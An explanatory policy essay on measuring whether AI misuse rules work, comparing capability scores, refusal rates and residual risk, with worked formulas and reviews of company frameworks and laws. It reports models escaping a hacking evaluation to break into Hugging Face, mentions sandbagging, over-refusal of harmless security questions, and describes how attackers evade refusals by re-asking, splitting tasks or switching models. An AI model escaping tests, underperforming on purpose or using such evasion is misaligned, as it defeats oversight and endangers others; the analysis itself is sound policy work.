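# Which outcome AI rules should change: residual risk after safeguards or raw capability scores

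## Capability tests, safeguards and what it means for a rule to work

AI safety rules are the laws, regulations and company policies that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI models. Many of them deal with misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers, and sometimes government bodies, test how much new models could help with such misuse, and the scores have risen quickly. Most of the rules require companies to run tests, add protections or restrict who may use a model, rather than make models less capable. The scores are therefore ill-suited to judging whether the rules work.

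### How a capability test works

A capability score is a model's result on a test of what it can do with its protections off or set aside. Testers start with the attack they are worried about. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, they work with specialists to find the bottlenecks, the steps where most would-be attackers get stuck. For biological weapons, one suspected bottleneck is hands-on laboratory skill, which means knowing why an experiment has failed and how to rescue it. The test is then a set of tasks that require that skill.

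OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports test results for a model released that September, includes a typical capability test. It consists of 322 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Each describes a virology experiment, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Astra scored 55.78%. SecureBio had put its questions to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this up to 31% and counted any higher score as a warning sign.

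Astra beat most virologists on hard written questions about virology, but that does not establish whether a beginner using it could do the laboratory work. The other tests in the same document gave mixed results. On 108 open-ended questions about repairing published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, below the 54% threshold for a strong expert. It scored above the thresholds on three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI decided to treat it as highly capable in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might change that assessment.

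Tests of hacking ability work the same way, but use practical tasks instead of questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts 70 short tasks by the experience they require. They range from 18 that a technically trained non-specialist could usually solve to 8 that require ten years or more in the field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a model gets five attempts at each task, because the same model may fail once and succeed the next time. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The score is the average success rate.

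Reducing such results to one number helps with decisions. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, recommends plotting the success rate against task difficulty. The curve starts near 100% and falls as tasks get harder. The tester picks a cut-off, say 10%, and the difficulty at which the curve crosses it is the model's capability level. This level doesn't measure risk by itself, because an attack usually takes several skills. A model that can only write deceptive emails does not make an autonomous attack on a large corporate network possible. Irregular considers the risk very different if the model also has even basic knowledge of how to exploit flaws and move from machine to machine.

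AISI also produces a single number by expressing a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The human times are weaker evidence than they look, because AISI timed real experts on somewhat more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or longer. The result also depends on the token limit. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a figure. A capability score therefore reflects the test's settings as well as the model.

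The most demanding cyber tests are ranges, simulated computer networks that the model must attack from start to finish. In December 2026 AISI published results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that this newer version of Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

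A few tests measure people's performance instead of the model's. Beginners attempt a simulated version of the harmful task, some with a model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing the task. These trials come closer to the real danger than any question set, but they are slow and expensive, so most published scores come from the model working alone.

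### Why testers switch the safeguards off

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. The most common is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals make capability tests unreliable, because a question the model declines to answer is scored the same as one it cannot answer. Astra scored 63.33% on another of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The expert line was 80%, so whether Astra scored above it depended on how refusals were counted. The 90% figure is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

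A cleaner method is to test a special version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, provides for this in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. Such tests are useful because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, even people with few resources can often get round refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into complying) or a little extra training. OpenAI adds that a single round of testing gives a lower bound on what the model can do, because users go on finding better prompts and tools after release.

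AISI likewise ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards disabled, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. This is sound practice for a capability test, but it also means that the score would not change if a company made its filters twice as good.

### The kinds of safeguard

Developers combine several kinds, which act at different points between the making of a model and its use:

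- Filtering the training data acts on what the model learns. Developers remove material on, say, weapons development before training begins, though much of that knowledge also serves medicine and defence, and a user can supply the missing pieces later.
- Trained refusals act on what the model does with its knowledge. The ability stays in place underneath, and a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the training.
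- Filters and monitoring act on the traffic between user and model. Separate programs read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, while logs let staff spot suspicious accounts and ban them.
- Access control acts on who the user is, through identity checks and different levels of permission for different groups.
- Security of the weights acts on theft. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or checks.

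Most of the descriptions above follow the Frontier Model Forum's later report on mitigations. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, also counts testing before release as a safeguard, because the results shape decisions about release. This section treats testing separately because a test does not by itself prevent anyone from misusing a model.

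If filtering the training data works, the model learns less and its capability score falls. The other four safeguards in this list don't change the score.

Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the filters and monitoring to catch. OpenAI also at first limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with defenders to get access later, and it encrypts the stored copies of the weights.

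### Release conditions

The number of these safeguards a company can use depends on the release condition, meaning the terms on which people can access the model. A company may keep the model for its own staff, open it to vetted users, offer it to the public as a service, or publish the weights for download.

Safeguards differ most between models offered as a service and models with downloadable weights. A company that offers a service runs the model on computers it controls. Every request passes through its filters, and it can fix a weakness, ban a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. This lets a hospital or laboratory run the model privately, adapt it and rely on it not changing unexpectedly. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or recall the model, and users can remove its refusals.

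AISI's tests show how little may prevent misuse of open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Another, GLM-5.2, scored about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic controls access to Opus 4.6 by offering it only as a service, whereas people can run GLM-5.2 without going through a company.

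### What it means for a rule to work

Suppose a law requires developers to check, before release, how easily an attacker can get round a model's safeguards, and to fix what they find. We could judge whether the law works at three levels. The first is whether companies run the checks and file the reports. The second is what changes as a result, such as whether attackers find it harder to get usable help from the model. The third is how much harm the law prevents by stopping attacks that would otherwise have happened.

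Compliance is the easiest outcome to observe but the least informative, since a company can file every report and leave its model as easy to misuse as before. The law is meant to prevent harm, but nobody can observe the harm it prevents.

The same difficulty arises in traffic law, which has a workable answer. Nobody judges a speed limit by engine power. The limit governs how people drive, so roads can become safer even as engines grow more powerful every year. A common measure is deaths per mile driven, which keeps an increase in traffic from hiding an improvement. Even a fall in that rate doesn't prove that the law worked, because brakes and emergency surgery improve too, and deaths might have fallen anyway. The law's effect is the difference between the deaths that occurred and the deaths that would have occurred without it. Researchers cannot observe the second number, called the counterfactual,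 but they can estimate it, for example from similar roads where the limit stayed the same.

The method depends on harms being common enough to count, as road deaths are, year by year and road by road. The harms that most concern the makers of AI rules, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack that disables a power grid, are so rare that counting them is nearly useless. If a kind of catastrophe would strike once in twenty years on average, and a rule cuts that danger by half, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 78% with the rule and 61% without it. A government could therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about whether its rule had worked, and no government would want to wait for a catastrophe to learn more.

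Hacking is far more common than that, but even there the absence of a rise in attacks is hard to interpret. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September software makers were issuing repairs at record rates, but Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with several explanations: the safeguards were holding, the repairs came in time, attackers were slow to take up the new tools, or the warning was too strong.

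To judge an AI rule before a disaster happens, people therefore need to measure something between what companies do and the harm itself. One candidate is residual risk, the expected harm that remains after accounting for safeguards and access conditions. Another is reach, meaning who can get hold of a dangerous capability and on what terms. A third is how long people remain exposed after a capability appears and before a defence against its misuse is complete. Some people reject the premise that capability should be left to grow, and hold that a rule works only if it slows that growth.

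## What current rules try to change, and why rising scores do not show that they fail

The main rules on severe misuse of AI include two American state laws, an EU code of practice, commitments that companies made to governments in Seoul and Washington, and the companies' own frameworks. None of them sets a maximum capability score. Where scores matter, a high score triggers duties about other things, such as what a company discloses or how much risk remains after safeguards.

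### Laws and commitments to governments

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and what mitigations it then applies. Under the law, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and mitigations. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its framework, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

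The law therefore acts most directly on information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the expertise, so California lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives public bodies the power to check it. Lawmakers can then write later rules with more knowledge of the risks. A fair test of SB 53 would be whether California now knows more than it would have without the law.

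New York's RAISE Act, one of the laws SB 53 inspired, uses the same definition of catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes both laws as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. This overstates SB 53, which requires a company to carry out the mitigations it has described without specifying how much risk they must remove.

The EU's rules go further on paper. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act itself includes relatively little about malicious misuse. But the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, requires extensive measures against such misuse. Companies that sign the code decide in advance what risk they will accept, and may proceed with a model only if its risks are "determined to be acceptable". They judge this after taking their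 safeguards into account, so the code targets residual risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, turns this into a release rule. If a model's residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does not release the model until further mitigations have reduced those risks enough.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 have a similar aim. The companies that signed them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under that wording, a very capable model is tolerable if its safeguards are good enough.

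The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is meant to change how the companies are organised. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January. Better organisation may well reduce risk, but a company could meet the December deadline without making any of its models harder to misuse.

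Words such as "acceptable" and "intolerable" constrain a company only if somebody defines them. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee found, in *Guardrails for growth*, that the UK had not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. All twelve company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The assessors scored written commitments rather than practice, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have revised their frameworks since. Still, unless a company states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders cannot check whether its residual risk is within that limit.

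### The companies' own frameworks

Most company frameworks use capability thresholds, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, defines as the points at which an ability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the design in detail. Staff test a model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, and gives the evidence that they work and an assessment of the residual risk. The group can recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend stronger ones or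 a more restricted release. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

Those options do not include making the model less capable. OpenAI states the principle in its list of changes from the previous version: "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

The two OpenAI documents define severe harm differently. Under the Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework uses the legal definition of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A harm too small to count as severe under the Preparedness Framework could therefore still count under the governance framework, so "residual risk" is clear only when the harm is specified.

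One provision of the Preparedness Framework does restrict capability. OpenAI must "halt further development" if a model reaches the higher of the framework's two thresholds, called Critical, before the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached this level in hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and it released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The pause gave OpenAI time to add protections, but Astra was still the company's most capable hacking model to that point.

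In August, OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. No replacement had appeared by early December. OpenAI's newer statements continue in the same direction. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sorts safeguards by stage: containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once outsiders can use it.

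Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, also aims at severe risks that may arise from powerful capabilities. A model that reaches one of its capability levels triggers a mitigation plan. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the previous version, it wrote that its assessments included "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The decision is again based on risk, with capability as an input.

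Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes residual risk most plainly. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each kind of threat and explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. This version of the policy, 3.4, has been in force since July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

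Anthropic now promises less about residual risk than it used to. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, the recommended standard is a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It does commit to keeping its protections at least as strong as they are now.

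### A threshold for capability and a threshold for harm

The frameworks differ more in how they word their thresholds, most clearly for hacking. OpenAI defines both of its hacking thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The Critical threshold requires much more, such as finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

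The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines its threshold by a consequence. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. An earlier version of its policy listed the danger but left the threshold undecided, and Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0 dropped the category without deciding on one. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 also omits it.

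Suppose testers show that a new model can break into a typical company network from start to finish. The model then meets OpenAI's High threshold. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, someone must also estimate how many criminals would use the model, how much more often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do beyond what they would have done anyway. If few criminals would use it, or the attacks they could automate cause little loss, the added harm may fall short of severe. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same capability can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. In principle, the reverse could also happen if a model that cannot automate any attack gave a little help to a very large number of fraudsters.

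Each wording has drawbacks. Testers can check a capability threshold directly, but it may trigger expensive precautions for a model that would add little harm, or miss one that would add a lot. A harm threshold is based on what people care about, but estimates of harm are much weaker evidence than test results. When Anterola and colleagues translated the companies' cyber thresholds into expected annual harm, they had to choose the success rates and attack volumes themselves, and they present these figures as illustrations.

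OpenAI defines some thresholds by uplift rather than capability. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, but today's novices can also use other companies' models, so a new model may help them a great deal relative to 2021 while adding little to what they already have. For hacking, the governance framework mixes the two approaches. Its middle tier keeps the language about removing bottlenecks but adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

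Google DeepMind's threshold mentions expected harm, but it concerns the risk a model adds before new safeguards rather than residual risk, because the company's capability levels describe models without additional mitigations. Making a filter twice as effective would not bring a model back below the threshold, and it would not change a model's standing at OpenAI either. The wording does allow for changes outside the company. If software makers fixed the flaws a model exploits, the harm the model could add would fall even if its score on an old test stayed the same.

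### The argument from rising scores

Someone who watches hacking scores climb from one model to the next may conclude that these rules are failing. The conclusion does not follow if three premises are true:

1. The rules use scores to trigger duties and do not set them as targets.
2. Scores rise because of computing power, data and better methods, which the rules leave alone.
3. A result is evidence about a rule only if the result would probably have been different without the rule.

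The texts of the rules support the claim that thresholds are triggers. A developer whose model crosses a threshold takes on obligations, and it breaks the rule only if it fails to meet them.

The claim about causes is mostly right but needs qualifying. Developers improve models by training them with more computing power and by finding more efficient methods. To explain what doubling progress would mean, Anthropic uses an example in which computing power and efficiency each triple, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing power. OpenAI adds that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before, and that better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, lets an existing model do more. SB 53 uses computing power to define which models it covers, but it doesn't limit how much developers can use.

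Safety duties can still slow development a little. One example is the August pause. Another is OpenAI's new monitoring, which Constantin reported checks every token for signs of dangerous activity and adds roughly 20% to the computing power a training run needs. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Computing power used for monitoring is not available for training, so scores may rise slightly more slowly. But a small delay is very hard to see in a steep upward trend, particularly when nobody knows how steep the trend would have been without these duties.

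Rising scores give little or no evidence that a rule has failed when they are about equally likely whether it works or not. Suppose an observer thinks a rule has a 50% chance of working, and expects scores to rise with 98% probability in either case. If scores then rise, the observer should still put the chance at 50%. Now suppose that a working rule would slow progress slightly, so that scores had a 96% chance of rising if the rule worked and 98% if it failed. After a rise, the estimate should drop from 50% to about 49.5%.

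A rising score alone is therefore almost no evidence that a rule of this kind fails, and no evidence that it works. This argument doesn't apply to proposals to limit the growth of capability, because those rules are supposed to change the score itself.

Better evidence would come from measuring something a rule should change if it works. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI's models went from failing AISI's hardest simulated network to solving it, while the share of cyber jailbreak attempts they refused rose sharply. Taken alone, these two measures give opposite impressions of whether the danger grew. The refusal rate at least measures something OpenAI's framework required of Astra, but it doesn't show how many of those refusals OpenAI would have trained into the model anyway, for commercial reasons or out of caution.

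A rule that attaches expensive duties to high scores can also push scores down by giving companies a motive to test less thoroughly. A model may also perform below its real ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans for this by using test methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. According to its governance framework, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. These precautions help, but they depend on the company's own judgement. Where outsiders cannot check the testing, a sudden fall in scores could be a warning sign.

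### Safeguards that do lower the score

Filtering the training data is the one safeguard that should lower the capability score, so the trend in scores might be evidence of whether filtering works.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why a higher score does not mean a safeguard failed. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of this open-weight model, removed cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the removal had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

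If a law had required Moonshot to remove the material, the right way to measure the law's effect would be to compare the new model with the same model without the removal. That comparison shows a drop of 9.5 points, which doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. An official who instead compared the new model with the old one would see a rise of 48 points, because general progress more than offset the drop, and might call the law a failure.

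It is much less certain that the effect is large enough to matter. A model that scores 81% is still a strong hacking tool, and an attacker can often try again after a failure. The score also doesn't show which abilities the model lost. Losing the hardest tenth of the tasks might stop the worst attacks, but if the model lost only a few scattered easy ones, that might not stop any. The test shows that the filter changed the model, but working out how much harm that prevents would take a separate estimate.

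Research on biology suggests that filtering can do more when the danger lies in specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without texts on dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after the main training.

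That resistance is most valuable in open-weight models, which have few other lasting safeguards. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A person with a good search tool and the right documents could therefore recover some of what the filter removed.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, where their filter removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction. Results vary with the filter, the model and the subject. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. That would fit the modest drop for Kimi, though one model is weak evidence.

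The researchers in these studies trained two models that differed only in the filter, so they could see what would have happened without it. Such comparisons are rare in AI policy. Making one with a frontier model would mean paying for a second enormous training run, so companies are more likely to compare small models and assume that the result carries over. A rule that required filtering could at least require that comparison, which would be far more informative than the new model's score alone.

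### Why companies should still report the score

The best argument for capability scores is that safeguards fail, and when they do, the harm depends on what the model can do. If a developer published only its residual risk, the public would have to trust its estimate of how well the safeguards work. The capability score shows how much harm could follow if that estimate is wrong.

A failure of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to test their full abilities, according to its later *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Its monitoring wasn't running either. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody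 was misusing the models, so the danger differed from the one most of these rules address, but the incident shows how a mistake about capability can lead to a missing safeguard. A company that stopped measuring capability, or measured it carelessly, would make that mistake more often.

The score is only a rough guide to the worst case, because one round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A published score should therefore come with a margin for later discoveries and the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model had. The margin matters even more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the model if the first estimate proves too low.

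Scores also determine how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose one model's safeguards stop 90% of misuse attempts and its successor's stop 95%. If people make as many attempts as before, half as many succeed. But if each success does three times as much damage, the expected harm still rises by 50%. Someone who saw only the better safeguards would think the risk had fallen. Companies therefore need to publish capability results and safeguard evidence together, for the same model and the same kind of attack.

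## Residual risk: what it is and what it is not

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after accounting for safeguards and access conditions. The term comes from safety engineering. Engineers who follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide to writing safety standards, use it for the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. For example, a guard on a cutting machine makes a worker less likely to lose a finger, but workers sometimes remove guards to clear a jam. The machine's residual risk covers all the injuries still expected after the guard is installed, including those that happen when workers remove it.

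Engineers also decide who is responsible for the risk that remains. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, developers of safety-critical systems document what they did about each remaining risk, and a "risk owner" then accepts it or spends more on reducing it. In the paper's AI example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer adds another kind of safety training. The feedback training may also have made the model more likely to flatter users, and the risk owner may accept that. When an AI developer accepts a risk of misuse, the people who bear it are mostly strangers, so outsiders have good reason to want to see how the developer estimated it.

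People often confuse residual risk with three other quantities. Risk before safeguards is the expected harm if the same model were available without safeguards. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with everything else available, including other companies' models. A refusal rate is the share of test requests a model turns down, and it does not measure harm.

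One model can have several residual risks, because the safeguards depend on how people use it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed but untested method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, therefore assesses a "configured system", meaning the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and setting. For example, the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

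### The formula

A simple estimate of residual risk multiplies four numbers:

*residual risk = attempts per year × share of attempts in which safeguards fail × added chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose people make 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed, and with its full help, 4% would. The model adds three percentage points, not four, because 1% would have succeeded anyway. In their risk models, Anterola and colleagues also separate the harm expected without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible.

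If the model had no safeguards, it would add 200 × 3% = 6 successful attacks a year. Now suppose its safeguards fail in 10% of attempts. Twenty attackers get the model's full help and the other 180 carry on without it, so the model adds 20 × 3% = 0.6 successful attacks a year.

The developer then releases a more capable model with better safeguards. Full help from this one raises the chance of success to 8%, but the safeguards fail in only 3% of attempts. The figures are invented, and the arithmetic comes out like this:

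| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 |
| Success without the model | 1% | 1% |
| Success with the model's full help | 4% | 8% |
| Attempts in which safeguards fail | 10% | 3% |
| Added successes per year without safeguards | 6 | 14 |
| Added successes per year with safeguards | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The capability score rose and residual risk fell by 30%. Expected annual harm is the expected number of successes per year multiplied by the harm per success. If each success costs $50 million, the older model's residual risk is $30 million a year and the newer one's is $21 million.

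The newer model is still much more dangerous if its safeguards disappear. If someone stole the weights and passed them round, it would add 14 successes a year, compared with 6 for the older model. How much this matters depends on the chance, in any year, that the weights leak and everyone gets full help for that year. If the chance is 1%, the newer model is still safer, at about 0.56 added successes a year on average against 0.65. Above roughly 2.2%, the newer model is riskier. A company that wants to claim its residual risk is falling therefore has to show that its security works, as well as its refusals.

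Different safeguards reduce different terms in the formula. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the kinds of claim a company might make about safeguards against malicious users. A robustness claim is that attackers cannot get dangerous help out of the model, which concerns the share of attempts in which safeguards fail. A trust-based access claim is that the people admitted will not misuse the model, which means fewer attempts. A usage monitoring claim is that staff and software catch attackers before the harm grows too large, so monitoring can reduce the harm per success even when it comes too late to stop the first answer. Developers can also share information with people outside the company and support defensive tools, both of which the Frontier Model Forum counts as mitigations. These can make attacks fail or do less damage whichever model the attacker used.

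A regulator could also start with the risk it would tolerate and calculate how often safeguards may fail. If it would tolerate at most 0.6 added successes a year, the older model's safeguards could fail in at most 10% of attempts, and the newer model's in at most about 4.3%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies commit in advance to the safeguard performance required at a given level of capability, and explain why each such pairing keeps residual risk within a stated tolerance.

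### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest simplification is its assumption that attackers do not adapt. It treats the 200 attempts and the 3% failure share as fixed, but people who run into a safeguard look for a way round it. They share jailbreaks that work and split dangerous tasks into innocent-looking pieces, which is why OpenAI says it made Astra's safeguards better at taking account of several conversations at once. A failure share measured before release can go out of date quickly. In the example, the newer model loses its whole advantage if the share rises from 3% to 4.3%, a difference few tests are precise enough to detect. Adaptation can also help the defenders, because good safeguards may persuade some people not to try.

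Attackers can also switch models. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, each with safeguards that fail in 10% of attempts, and the failures are independent. An attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting help from at least one. If every attacker did this, the five models would together add about 2.5 successes a year, four times the 0.6 each company would calculate from its own product alone. One company could then halve its own failure rate and barely change the total.

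Another problem is that the numbers depend on each other. Srivastava's breakdown of losses from AI failures multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm once the controls have acted, and the severity of that harm, with each term conditional on the ones before it. For misuse, the added chance of success should therefore be estimated for the people who get past the safeguards, who may differ from the average attacker. If the 20 attackers who beat the older model's safeguards have some training, and the model raises their chances by ten percentage points instead of three, it adds 2 successes a year instead of 0.6. Using the average attacker could also overstate the risk, since experts may need the model less.

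The formula treats help as all or nothing, although a model may refuse the crucial step and still give useful advice on the rest. It also holds the harm per successful attack constant, although a model that makes attacks more likely to succeed may also make them more harmful. If successful attacks with the newer model did 43% more harm, that would cancel the 30% fall in residual risk.

Finally, expected harm is an average. A certain loss of $10 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but a government could easily absorb the first and might struggle with a $10 billion loss. Srivastava separates expected loss from loss in extreme cases for this kind of reason, and an estimate of residual risk for biological weapons would need to do the same.

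The calculation is still useful because it requires a company to say which number it thinks its safeguards have changed and by how much, and other people can then dispute that claim. Published estimates of these quantities cover a few kinds of attack and have wide ranges.

### Why a refusal rate is not residual risk

The refusal rate is the figure companies most often publish about safeguards, but it isn't necessarily the missing term in the formula. If it were, Astra's rate of 91.5% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests would mean that safeguards fail in 8.5% of attempts, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

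A test counts requests, however, while the formula counts attempted attacks, and one attacker can send many requests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten tries would give the attacker a 59% chance of at least one useful answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure would be above 99%. In practice, the tries are not independent, because a model that refuses a trick once will often refuse it again, and monitoring may lead to a ban before the tenth try. Even so, a refusal rate measured one request at a time makes the model look harder to misuse than it is for an attacker who keeps trying.

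The rate also covers only one layer, Astra's trained refusals. OpenAI runs separate classifiers behind that layer and looks for abuse afterwards. If the classifiers caught nine in ten of the requests that the model let through, less than 1% would get past both. This assumes that jailbreaks that work on the model do not tend to work on the classifiers too. The second layer adds no protection against a jailbreak that defeats both, so companies need to test the layers together as well as separately.

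Refusals also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra explains that the company trained the model to apply a stricter boundary to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A single refusal rate for the whole product might therefore understate the protection against flagged users and overstate it against an attacker who has not been flagged.

A company could reach a 100% refusal rate on harmful computer security requests by training a model to refuse every question on the subject, including those from people trying to repair their own systems. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. A refusal rate on harmful requests should therefore come with the rate of mistaken refusals on harmless ones.

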